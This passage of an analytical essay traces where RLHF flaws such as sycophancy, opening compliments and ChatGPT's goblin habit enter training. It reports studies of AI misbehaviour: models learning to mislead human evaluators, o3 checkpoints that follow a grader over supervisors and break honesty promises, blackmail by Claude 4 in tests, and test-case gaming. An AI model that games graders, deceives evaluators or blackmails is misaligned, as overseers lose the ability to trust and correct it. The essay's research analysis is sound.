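Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Most of their tests pointed to light tails. The larger model's scores on 16,000 sequences generated by a chatbot were approximately normal, although its scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model overrated. Using the best of these in 1% of answers would have added more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03 points.

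Catastrophic Goodhart is therefore unlikely to explain a compliment that the reward model overrates by 2 points. The assumption that errors are independent of quality is a bigger problem for flaws like this. If warm answers in the training data also tended to be accurate, the error depends on the same features as quality does. Kwa and colleagues think real reward errors probably aren't independent of quality, and argue that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked despite imperfect rewards.

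### From biased comparisons to sycophantic answers

Shapira and colleagues use the formula for the optimal policy to connect rater bias with sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. Let f be 1 if an answer has this flaw and 0 if it doesn't. For each prompt, they prove that

change in the flaw's rate = Cov(f, exp(r / b)) / Z

where the covariance is over the reference model's answers. When the KL penalty is strong, this is approximately Cov(f, r) / b, so the flaw becomes more common if flawed answers have higher scores on average. More generally, if the reference model shows the flaw at rate p,

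change = p · (1 − p) · (m1 − m0) / Z

where m1 is the average of exp(r / b) among flawed answers and m0 is the average among the others. The factor p · (1 − p) is small when the reference model almost always behaves the same way. A model that confidently corrects a false claim before RLHF therefore has little room to become sycophantic about it.

Because the exponential gives extra weight to very high scores, a few high-scoring flawed answers can matter more than the average score of all flawed answers. For example, suppose every plain answer to a prompt scores 1, while 90% of flattering answers score 0 and 10% score 3. Flattering answers then average 0.3, which is 0.7 below plain answers. Starting from a 50% rate of flattery, training with b = 5 reduces it to 47%, but training with b = 0.5 raises it to 85%, the opposite of what a developer would predict from the averages alone.

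Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward back to the raters. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one directly show which kind raters prefer. For each such pair, they compute the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, then average over pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' preferences exactly and data is unlimited, this average equals the mean reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers. A positive value means that weak optimization will increase sycophancy.

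The average log-odds can be negative even if raters choose agreement more often than not. Suppose agreeing answers win 60% of the time on nine tenths of the pairs and 1% of the time on the rest. Agreement then wins 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds is 0.9 · 0.41 − 0.1 · 4.60, or about −0.09, because agreement loses so heavily on that last tenth.

To test how often agreeing with a user earns a higher reward than correcting them, the researchers added a false belief or a challenge such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to factual questions. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones, which were scored by three open reward models with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

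They then used best-of-n to select answers from a separate fine-tuned model. As n grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the average reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. A version of the same model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the fine-tuned version.

The best-of-n result is good evidence that the reward gap controls the direction of change. The 30% to 40% figure is less certain, because the agreeing and correcting answers came from different instructions and may have differed in tone or confidence. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have preferred an encouraging style rather than agreement itself. They also used small public reward models and say that deployed systems often use much larger ones.

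Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of each sycophantic answer. The smallest penalty that prevents the flaw from becoming more common is

b · log(m1 / m0)

or zero if this is negative. The resulting policy is the closest one to the ordinary RLHF policy, as measured by KL divergence, that is no more sycophantic than the reference model. In the running example with a gap of −0.58, the penalty is 0.58 points. It stops the compliment from rising to 76%, but the rate stays at 50%, where it began. Getting it down to 1% would take a penalty of about 2.9 points.

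Shapira and colleagues prove this result but didn't train a model with the penalty. They cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. The method needs a reliable detector during training, and agreement expressed through tone or selective framing is hard to detect. An opening compliment is much easier to detect, though a policy might still learn to flatter users in ways the detector misses.

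Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when raters write the prompts themselves, since they may favour answers that confirm their own beliefs. They haven't tested this.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning step. It relies on the same optimum. Since r(y) = b · log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + b · log Z, any policy implies a reward for each answer. The Z term is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when two scores are subtracted. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives, for each comparison,

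−log sigmoid(b · log(π(winner) / π_ref(winner)) − b · log(π(loser) / π_ref(loser)))

Training lowers this loss by making winners more likely and losers less likely, relative to the reference model.

DPO keeps the effects of bad labels. If noisy raters choose the plain egg answer 80.6% of the time, the best-fitting policy has an implied reward gap of 1.42. With b = 0.5 and a starting policy that opens half its answers with the compliment, the trained policy does so in 5.5% of answers, the same as in two-stage RLHF. When both answers in a pair open with the same words, the probabilities of those words cancel in the loss, so the comparison still provides no evidence about the compliment. The policy network can also learn a shortcut such as "warm answers win", just as a reward model can. A developer can still measure the reward gap, but has to compute it from the policy's probabilities.

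In *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) identify three problems that DPO shares with ordinary RLHF: corrupted labels, overoptimization and excessive length. They prove that DPO and RLHF are equivalent under idealized conditions, which helps explain why they share these problems. Their modified version of DPO estimates the noise in each label, discourages answers unlike those in the data, and penalizes length.

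Aouad and colleagues cite separate 2024 work that found the same rise and fall in quality for direct methods, so removing the reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization.

### When optimization makes a flaw harder to see

Optimization can also make a model's errors harder to spot. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are correct, 20% are obviously wrong and 10% are convincingly wrong. Raters can't tell the convincingly wrong answers from correct ones, so the reward model scores both 1 and scores obviously wrong answers −1. With b = 0.5, the optimal policy is correct 87% of the time, obviously wrong 0.5% and convincingly wrong 12%. Raters could spot two thirds of the errors before training but only about 4% afterwards.

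*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect in experiments with people. Participants had limited time, for example three to ten minutes, to judge whether a model had correctly answered difficult reading questions (from the QuALITY dataset) or programming problems (from APPS). RLHF made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS. The researchers used a standard RLHF pipeline and had not intended the models to mislead anyone.

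Both tasks are hard, so many of the errors were probably never easily visible. But a flaw counts as easily visible only if raters can find it in the time they normally have, so a mistake can stop being easily visible when the model learns to present it more persuasively. A compliment in the first line can't become hidden in this way, because a rater only has to read it.

### Policies that follow the grader

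A policy can also earn the right rewards in training but learn the wrong rule. With a gap of 2.94, it might learn never to compliment the question, or it might learn to leave out compliments whenever it predicts that a grader will dislike them. Both policies give the same answers in training, but the second may start complimenting questions again if it predicts that a grader will like it.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, tested for this kind of behaviour by fine-tuning two copies of a model on fictional documents, such as news articles and academic papers. The first copy's documents implied that the grader rewards a certain coding style and that another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. The second copy's documents reversed the two preferences.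 The "grader gap" is how much more often the first copy uses the style than the second, and a large positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the other authority's.

The main tests used several checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model, with no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. In documents where two other authorities conflicted, the gap stayed small and comparatively flat.

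The researchers found a similar pattern in two honesty tests. In one, a model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. The late checkpoint's honesty depended much more than the early checkpoint's on what it believed the grader rewarded. In a separate example, a late checkpoint received a request for a random odd number, along with stray-looking metadata about a grader that rewards even numbers. It replied with 4, a mistake any rater would notice.

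Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in their rewards. For a model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average grader gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version. The difference was much smaller for a model based on Kimi K2.5, which Redwood also considered a weaker case.

These results concern reinforcement learning beyond human preference labels. The o3 run aimed at capabilities, and the fictional documents about coding style described graders for tasks with checkable answers. The checkpoints were not the finished o3 released to users. The study therefore doesn't show that ordinary RLHF makes chatbots seek a grader's approval, but it shows that a model's good behaviour can depend on its beliefs about the grader. Such a model could leave out compliments in every test it expects to penalize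 them. Højmark and colleagues recommend checking for reward-seeking during training rather than only after release.

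## How to find the stage at which a flaw entered

To find out why a chatbot opens its answers with "What a wonderful question!", a developer first needs a reliable way to count the compliments. A text search will catch most of them. A language model can look for the rest, once the developer has checked its labels against a few hundred answers labeled by hand. The prompts and sampling settings have to stay the same across measurements, or the count may change even though the model has not.

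A thousand answers are enough to measure a rate near 50% to within about three percentage points, but they can miss a rare habit entirely. If a chatbot mentions goblins in one answer out of a thousand on average, a sample of that size has a 37% chance of containing no goblins.

### A test for each stage

| Stage | Test | Result that implicates the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Search the training data for similar prompts, and for pairs in which only one answer has the flaw | There are few or none |
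| Labels | Have fresh raters compare matched answers with and without the flaw | They reject the flaw much more often than the training labels do |
| Reward model | Score the same matched answers | The reward gap is much smaller than the labels justify, or negative |
| Policy optimization | Measure the flaw's rate in the fine-tuned model, in best-of-n samples and at successive reinforcement learning checkpoints | The reward gap is positive, but the flaw stays common or spreads during reinforcement learning |

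The data search should count answers without a compliment as well as egg questions, because a dataset can contain thousands of egg questions and hardly any such answers. The developer should also search the fine-tuning data, because the policy may have learned the habit there. A low count means that missing examples may have caused the flaw, but the developer has to add them and retrain to confirm it.

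For the rating test, the developer can delete the compliment from 200 flattering answers and show both versions to fresh raters, without hurrying them or telling them what to look for. If 95% of the verdicts favour the plain answer, the margin of error is about three percentage points. The developer then checks how often the training labels favoured the plain answer in pairs of similar quality. If the fresh raters prefer the answers with the compliment, the labels recorded raters' taste correctly, and the developer disagrees with the raters about what counts as a flaw.

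Scoring the same 200 pairs with the reward model makes the losses at each stage comparable. In the running example, the reward gap is 2.94 for careful verdicts, 1.42 for the training labels and −0.58 for the reward model, so it fell by 1.52 points at the labeling stage and by another 2 at the reward model stage. Some of the pairs should come from late in training, because a reward model that judges the fine-tuned model's answers well may misjudge answers produced later.

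Best-of-n sampling helps to separate the effect of the reward from that of the training algorithm, because it uses the reward model but doesn't train the policy. Shapira and colleagues point out that when preference training amplifies sycophancy, it is often unclear whether the learned reward, the algorithm or both are responsible. Suppose half of the fine-tuned model's answers contain the compliment and all are otherwise equally good. The best of four will then be a flattering answer about 94% of the time if the gap is negative and 6% of the time if it is positive. Real answers also differ in other ways, so the shift will be smaller, but an increase in flattery under best-of-n can't come from the reinforcement learning algorithm.

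To check the reinforcement learning stage, the developer can compare the measured rate with the rate the optimal-policy formula predicts. With a gap of 1.42, b = 0.5 and a starting rate of 50%, the compliment should end up in 5.5% of answers. If it still appears in 40%, the developer can look for the reason in the checkpoints. A steady decline suggests that training stopped too early. A rate that falls and then rises suggests that the policy has shifted to answers that the reward model misjudges, or that rewards on other prompts are reinforcing the habit.

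### Tracking sycophancy through open models

Outside researchers can run the last of these tests on models whose developers publish every checkpoint. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) did this for SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. Their three benchmarks measure how often a model drops a correct answer when the user pushes back, how often it shares an opinion the user has stated, and how often its advice protects the user's self-image.

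After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training, which their developers did with DPO or a similar method. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Emotional validation of the user, the measure closest to the egg compliment, rose sharply during supervised fine-tuning in all three model families.

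The 92% figure overstates fine-tuning's contribution. On the opinion benchmark, a model that ignored the user's view would score about 50%. The base model for Tülu 3 scored 72.1%, the fine-tuned model 84.8% and the DPO model 92.0%. Of the 19.9 points added after pretraining, fine-tuning contributed 12.7 and DPO 7.2. For OLMo 3, fine-tuning added 8.0 points and DPO 2.2, but the final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, added 11.7.

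Yang and colleagues also scored the training data against an internal activation pattern they associate with sycophancy. Fine-tuning and preference examples had similar scores overall, but the models were trained on between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. In all three families, the answers that won preference comparisons scored higher on average than those that lost, so the preference labels did lean towards sycophancy.

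The main limitation is that frontier models wrote a sizable share of the fine-tuning data, and those models had been through preference training themselves. If raters' taste for agreement shaped the frontier models, Tülu 3 could have picked it up by imitating them before anyone compared Tülu 3's own answers. A test that points to fine-tuning therefore identifies where the flaw entered Tülu 3, but the flaw may have started in the preference labels used to train another model.

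The result also depends on what researchers count as sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a wrong suggestion shifts a model's answer probabilities (the push) and how far ahead the correct answer was beforehand (the lead). A model changes its answer only if the push exceeds the lead. A push of 2 points of log-odds will change the answer of a model whose lead is 1 but not of one whose lead is 5, although the suggestion influenced both equally. Post-training made the lead about two to twenty times as large, so a model can change its answer less often afterward even if it gives the user's claim just as much weight.

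Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints and found two behaviours with different origins. When a prompt contained someone's wrong answer, the base models already gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger with a poor record. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers, while post-trained models abandoned theirs more often. In the Tülu 3 family, the fine-tuned model did this most and DPO reduced the problem, whereas in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage. Someone investigating "sycophancy" in general could blame pretraining, fine-tuning or preference training, so it is better to track one narrowly defined habit, such as the opening compliment.

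Equal rates at two stages can also mislead. Two checkpoints might both compliment users in half of their answers but on different prompts, in which case the later one would not have simply inherited the habit. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) examines 741 checkpoints to test how well earlier ones predict a released model's response to pressure on particular items.

### When several stages share the blame

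In the running example, noisy labels and the reward model's 2-point error together raise the share of answers with the compliment from 50% to 76%. Cleaning only the labels lowers the share to 13%, correcting only the reward model lowers it to 5.5%, and doing both lowers it to 0.3%.

Either repair gets rid of most of the compliments, so a developer could reasonably call either fault the cause. How much credit each repair receives depends on which is made first. Cleaning the labels first removes 63 percentage points, and correcting the reward model then removes another 13. Correcting the reward model first removes 71 points, and cleaning the labels then removes another 5. Averaging each repair's effect over the two orders (the Shapley value in game theory) gives 34 points for the labels and 42 for the reward model. This average is only a convention for dividing credit, and neither repair on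 its own would change the rate by its averaged amount.

Testing one repair at a time can also make real causes look unimportant. If the fine-tuned model opened 99% of its answers with the compliment, the same faults would leave the final rate at 99.7%. Cleaning only the labels would reduce it to 94%, and correcting only the reward model would reduce it to 85%. A developer who tried each repair separately might give up on both, although together they would reduce the rate to 22%.

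One fault can also produce another. Kutasov and colleagues blamed the blackmail in their tests of Claude 4 mainly on a coverage gap. Selecting good training transcripts with an AI judge helped little, and using Anthropic's preference model instead gave even worse results. They believe the preference model was poorly calibrated on how an AI should behave in such situations. Scoring matched answers would have implicated the preference model, though it may have lacked relevant examples just as the policy did.

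Among other developers' investigations, the one by Kutasov and colleagues is the closest to OpenAI's accounts of its own flaws, though it relied more on experiments. They describe their usual process as proposing a root cause, training with and without the suspected component, looking for a fix that works on tests unlike the training data, and monitoring a full-scale run. To check whether the rewards were at fault, they started reinforcement learning from four versions of a small Claude model whose earlier training differed. Alignment improved even in the version without any special preparation.

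Tests need to include situations unlike the model's training, because a flaw can disappear from familiar tests while its cause remains. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell nearly to zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those scenarios.

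### Goblins in ChatGPT

ChatGPT's overuse of the word "goblin" was unusually easy to measure. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company was already checking for verbal tics because users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. It included these two words only because a safety researcher had noticed a few mentions of goblins and asked colleagues to add them.

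The numbers didn't seem alarming at the time, but the increase after GPT-5.4 was larger. OpenAI then found that the goblins were concentrated in an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language. This setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The rate per response was therefore

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times as high as in the rest of ChatGPT. That shows which setting had the habit but not which stage of training was responsible, because a request for playful language might produce goblins even if nothing had gone wrong in training.

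For evidence about training, OpenAI compared the rewards for reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the rewards for outputs on the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality was higher on average for outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets. If there were 21, for example, 76.2% would be 16 of them. If the reward were equally likely to favour either kind of output in each dataset, it would favour the outputs with those words in at least 16 of the 21 about 1.3% of the time.

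This comparison resembles the matched-pair test, but the outputs may have differed in more than one word. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. Deleting the creature from each output and scoring it again would have separated the creature's effect on the score from the effect of playfulness elsewhere in the answer.

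The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions of goblins also rose without them. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found nearly the same relative increase in each. This would be expected if training strengthened a single tendency that operates under all prompts. For example, if training tripled the odds of a goblin mention under every prompt, a rate of 3% with the Nerdy instructions would rise to 8.5%, and a rate of 0.04% without them would rise to 0.12%, so most users would still rarely see one.

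In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) recreated this kind of transfer in a controlled experiment. They fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models to mention goblins in every answer, using a different system prompt for each model, then tested them under other prompts. The habit spread widely when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant" but stayed largely confined to some distinctive prompts. Across goblins and three other trained behaviours, habits spread less when the training prompt moved the model's internal state further from its default. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

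Earlier training also affected the spread. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to respond under a playful prompt much as it would by default, then taught it sycophancy under that prompt. The difference between the sycophancy rate under the playful prompt and the average rate elsewhere was 5.6 points, compared with 26.0 without the first step. The experiments make OpenAI's explanation more plausible but don't test it directly, because these models learned by imitation and OpenAI's learned from rewards.

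The overuse of "goblin" could also spread through fine-tuning data, because developers often fine-tune later models on an earlier model's answers. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

A simple model shows when such a loop keeps growing. Suppose reinforcement learning multiplies the rate of a rare word by k, and a fraction f of the next model's fine-tuning data consists of recycled answers. If the other data contains no goblins and each fine-tuned model matches the rate in its data, then

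next rate = f · k · current rate

With k = 2, the habit's rate grows by 20% per generation when the recycling fraction f is 0.6 and shrinks by 20% when f is 0.4. If the developer removes the reward, so that k = 1, the next model still has the habit at 60% of the previous rate when f is 0.6. The final model could therefore have a flaw that no reward in its own training encouraged.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did outside that setting. OpenAI doesn't say how much of this came from the recycled answers and how much from any rewards still in use when training began. Because the company removed the reward and filtered the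 data together, an improvement in later models won't show how much each change helped.

OpenAI's largest omission is whether the Nerdy reward came from a reward model trained on human preference labels or from an AI grader following written instructions. If it came from labels, raters may have enjoyed an occasional goblin, or the reward model may have treated goblins as a sign of playfulness in general. If it came from an AI grader, perhaps no rater ever compared an answer that mentioned goblins with one that didn't. OpenAI also doesn't report the size of the reward gap or the result of retraining a model without that reward. Its evidence strongly implicates the reward signal but doesn't show whether human labels contributed.

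### The GPT-4o update

Flattery is harder to count than mentions of goblins, and OpenAI has published no measurements of how often GPT-4o flattered users before and after the April 2025 update. The update combined several changes, including new uses of feedback, memory and fresher data. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial individually but that together they might have made the model more sycophantic, so the flaw may not trace to any single change.

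The change OpenAI describes in most detail is an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which it believes helped weaken the main reward signal. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that teams inside the company reached a similar conclusion after examining the update's components.

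Lambert (2025), writing as an outsider in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI had trained a reward model to predict users' feedback clicks and that this model was too easy to over-optimize. He also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answer, as with clicks. Clicks also don't compare answers, so a thumbs-up for a flattering answer doesn't show that the user would have preferred it to a plain one.

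To distinguish between these explanations, OpenAI could report how differently each signal rewards matched flattering and non-flattering answers, how often successive checkpoints flatter users, and how a version trained without the click reward behaves. The rollback doesn't identify the cause, because it removed all of the changes together. It may also have restored a model that already flattered users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which included the March version that OpenAI brought back. If the click reward was new in April, something else probably contributed to the flattery in March.

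The investigation also found that a flaw can reach the public even after reviewers notice it, because the company may release the model anyway. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update, but some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. The company had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy and decided to launch because of the positive results from users, a decision it later called wrong.

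The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on the same kind of evidence. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks among the metrics it uses in such tests. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up more often, the flattery that the reward encouraged will look like an improvement in the test. The expert testers' impressions were more independent evidence, though harder to quantify.

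Accounts disagree about how clearly the testers identified the problem. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and, according to three employees, set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Readers can use their reporting to partly check OpenAI's account of the release decision. For the training data and rewards, both in this case and in the goblin case, the public depends on what OpenAI chose to disclose.

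A developer can test for this route by searching the review records for complaints made before the launch. If nobody had noticed the flaw, better evaluations or more varied testers might help, but if somebody had, the company needs to change how it weighs such warnings. OpenAI says it will now block launches when qualitative signals point to behaviour problems, even if A/B tests look good.

A milder version of the same thing happened with GPT-5.5. Employees testing it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, immediately noticed the goblins, and the company released the model with an extra instruction. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes the instruction, which was never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Such an instruction can hide the habit from users without removing it from the model,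 so anyone measuring the habit has to switch the instruction off first.

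## What raters' advantage over the model explains, stage by stage

The evaluator-advantage account is an argument in four steps:

1. People can understand what current models write.
2. Judging an answer is easier than writing one.
3. Raters' feedback is therefore mostly right.
4. Training on that feedback therefore produces a well-behaved model.

The first half of this argument has defenders in alignment research, which tries to get AI systems to act as people intend. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, called it "a very general principle" that evaluation is easier than generation. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he writes that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because models aren't really superhuman yet and people can read and understand their outputs. His colleague Evan Hubinger argues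 in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that overseeing systems less smart than humans shouldn't be that hard. A person who can see from a transcript whether it is problematic can judge it reliably.

Neither Leike nor Hubinger claims that good feedback is enough. Leike lists obvious faults in models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet gaming its test cases and o3 lying frequently. Hubinger treats how a model generalizes from its training as a separate problem that developers have already run into. The four-step argument goes further than either.

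Easily visible flaws are a good test of the argument because people can spot them however capable the model is. If a model wrote proofs nobody could follow but opened them with "What a wonderful question!", any rater would notice the opening. If such a flaw survives training, the reason can't be that the model has become more capable than its raters.

### Capability and ease of judging

People who give this explanation often merge the idea that raters are more capable than the model with the idea that judging takes less skill or effort than producing. Either can be true without the other. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that solving a sudoku takes a long time but checking a finished grid is trivial. Someone can therefore check the work of a far better solver. Conversely, a reader can understand everything the model did and still be slow to judge it. Hubinger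 notes that some transcripts are now so long and complex that people find problems faster with a model's help, even though nothing in them is fundamentally beyond human oversight.

Judging an answer isn't always easier than producing one. John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the intuition that it is easier comes from a class of problems called NP, which are roughly the problems whose solutions are easy to check. They therefore can't show that solutions are easy to check in general.

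If RLHF works because raters are more capable than the model, it should start to fail as models overtake them. But if it works because judging is easy, it could keep working long after that for outputs that are easy to judge, such as sudoku grids and compliments.

In a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike describes an OpenAI experiment that used a small language model in place of the rater. Researchers trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. The larger model did noticeably better than the small one on a range of standard language tasks, but barely better on reward modelling. Leike takes this as some evidence that RLHF won't keep working once models are smarter than raters. He adds that people aren't weak supervisors yet, because they can usually tell whether a chatbot's response is good,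 and that a small model is an imperfect substitute for a person. If the result applies to people, it also matters today, because it suggests that a reward model will mostly reproduce its raters' mistakes instead of correcting them.

Training can also change how easy an answer is to judge. In another experiment from the same talk, people had 45 seconds to decide whether a model's solution to a school mathematics problem was right. When reinforcement learning rewarded the model only for correct solutions, people became less accurate as training went on. They became more accurate when it also rewarded the model for convincing a small checking model, while a second model tried to pass off wrong solutions as correct. Wen and colleagues' finding that RLHF made wrong answers more convincing is further evidence that training can make answers harder to judge.

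A comment on *A minimal viable product for alignment* generalizes this into the objection that optimizing for work that looks promising to a reviewer also encourages work that fools the reviewer. This objection is serious for long proofs and research plans, but matters little for an opening compliment.

### From good judgment to good behaviour

Assuming that raters are more capable than the model and that judging is easy, the table shows what this ensures at each stage and what the developer has to supply in some other way.

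| Stage | What raters' advantage secures | What else the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Raters would judge the missing answers correctly if they saw them | Prompts like the ones users send, and answers without the flaw to compare |
| Labels | Raters make fewer slips and overlook fewer flaws | Raters who dislike the flaw, and a way to record it when another quality decides the comparison |
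| Reward model | The reward model has better labels to learn from | Pairs that separate the flaw from the good qualities that usually accompany it |
| Policy optimization | Nothing directly, because raters don't judge the answers during this stage | Enough pressure to remove inherited habits, and fresh labels for new kinds of answer |

The clearest benefit is in labelling. In the running example, with an accurate reward model, replacing noisy labels with careful ones cut the compliment's final rate from 5.5% to 0.3%.

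But careful raters also record their own tastes more faithfully. Suppose 60% of raters enjoy the compliment. With 16% of labels flipped at random, the flattering answer wins

0.60 × 0.84 + 0.40 × 0.16 = 56.8%

of the time, and optimization with b = 0.5 raises the compliment from 50% of answers to 63%. If the raters stop making mistakes, the flattering answer wins 60% of the time and the final rate is 69%. Better judgment has made the flaw more common, because the raters never considered it a flaw.

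Feedback can also be mostly right but wrong about one habit. Suppose a developer agrees with 99% of 30,000 labels, and the other 300 are all on pairs that differ only in a compliment. If the dataset has 400 such pairs, the response with the compliment wins 75% of them, which gives a reward gap of −ln(0.75/0.25), or −1.10. A random audit of the labels would find the raters about 99% accurate, but a reward model trained on those labels could still learn to favour compliments.

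Better judgment from raters helps less at the other stages. Even perfect raters can't mark down a gushing reply to a eulogy if they never see the reply. A reward model can still learn to reward warmth from comparisons in which raters chose the more accurate response. Even with perfect labels, a policy can keep much of a habit it learned in fine-tuning.

Good judgment is therefore valuable, but good feedback ensures good behaviour only if the conditions in the table's last column hold. A developer may meet those conditions by accident, for instance because the fine-tuned model rarely flattered anyone even before RLHF. RLHF would then appear to have worked because of its raters, even though much of the good behaviour came from the starting model.

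### Correcting flaws after training

Developers can look at the trained model, notice a leftover flaw and correct it, so they don't have to get everything right in one pass. In 2022, Leike listed iteration and the ease of evaluation as separate reasons for optimism. Hubinger says that once people can recognize a problem in a transcript, they can "iterate from there" to fix it. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, argues that alignment is easier than expected because "we can fail at it many times and still be OK".

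This version of the account applies to every stage, because a developer can often correct a flaw without knowing where it came from. Leike reports that Anthropic made new supervised examples, new prompts for reinforcement learning and synthetic data for reward modelling to stop models from taking harmful actions, such as blackmail, when they work as agents. These remedies address both poor coverage and bad rewards. The discussion of *"Sharp left turn" discourse* includes a similar argument about coverage, that developers gain experience with each generation of models and can add whatever they find missing to the training data or to the written specification of how the model should behave.

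In addition, the judgments that matter most here come from developers and regular users, who see hundreds of answers and so can catch habits like the goblins. Even an excellent rater comparing two answers may have no reason to penalize such a habit.

Raters' advantage over the model helps only if someone checks the situations where a flaw appears. Leike says that agentic misalignment fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. But Kutasov and colleagues found that the correction carried over only partly to situations unlike those in Sonnet 4.5's training.

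Leike prefers automated auditing as an overall measure. One model receives a scenario to investigate, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to get the model under test to misbehave. A separate model then judges the transcript. He calls the method very imperfect but the best available, and reports large improvements between May and November 2025. But a shutdown scenario won't show how often a model praises ordinary questions. Somebody has to think of counting compliments, or ask a model to look for unexpected habits, to find that out.

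Someone also has to act on the finding. Suppose each release brings a certain number of new visible habits, and developers remove a fraction q of the old ones before the next release. Then

habits in next release = new habits + (1 − q) · habits in current release

and the number settles at new habits / q. If developers notice 80% of habits and act on half of those, q is 0.4. With two new habits per release, the total settles at five. Noticing every habit but still acting on half lowers it to four. Acting on every habit they notice lowers it to 2.5. Even if developers find and fix everything between releases, each new model still ships with its two new habits.

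We should therefore expect iteration to remove particular flaws over time, though any released model may still have visible ones. The goblins fit this prediction only loosely, since OpenAI first measured them after GPT-5.1 and still had to suppress them with an instruction in GPT-5.5.

Another condition is the speed of AI progress. Leike warns that automated research could make AI capabilities improve much faster, leaving less time to learn how to align superhuman systems. He compares working on models whose actions people can't understand to improving a score on a test "that you can't look at and don't fully trust". People will still be able to read a compliment in a model's answer, but developers may have less time to notice it and more urgent faults to correct.

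### Whether simple judgments are easy to learn

Another reply is that a judgment that is simple for people may also be simple for a reward model to learn, so correct labels about visible flaws should generalize well. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) provides the best support for this. It examines why training through a reward model tends to work better than DPO, which trains the policy directly on the labels.

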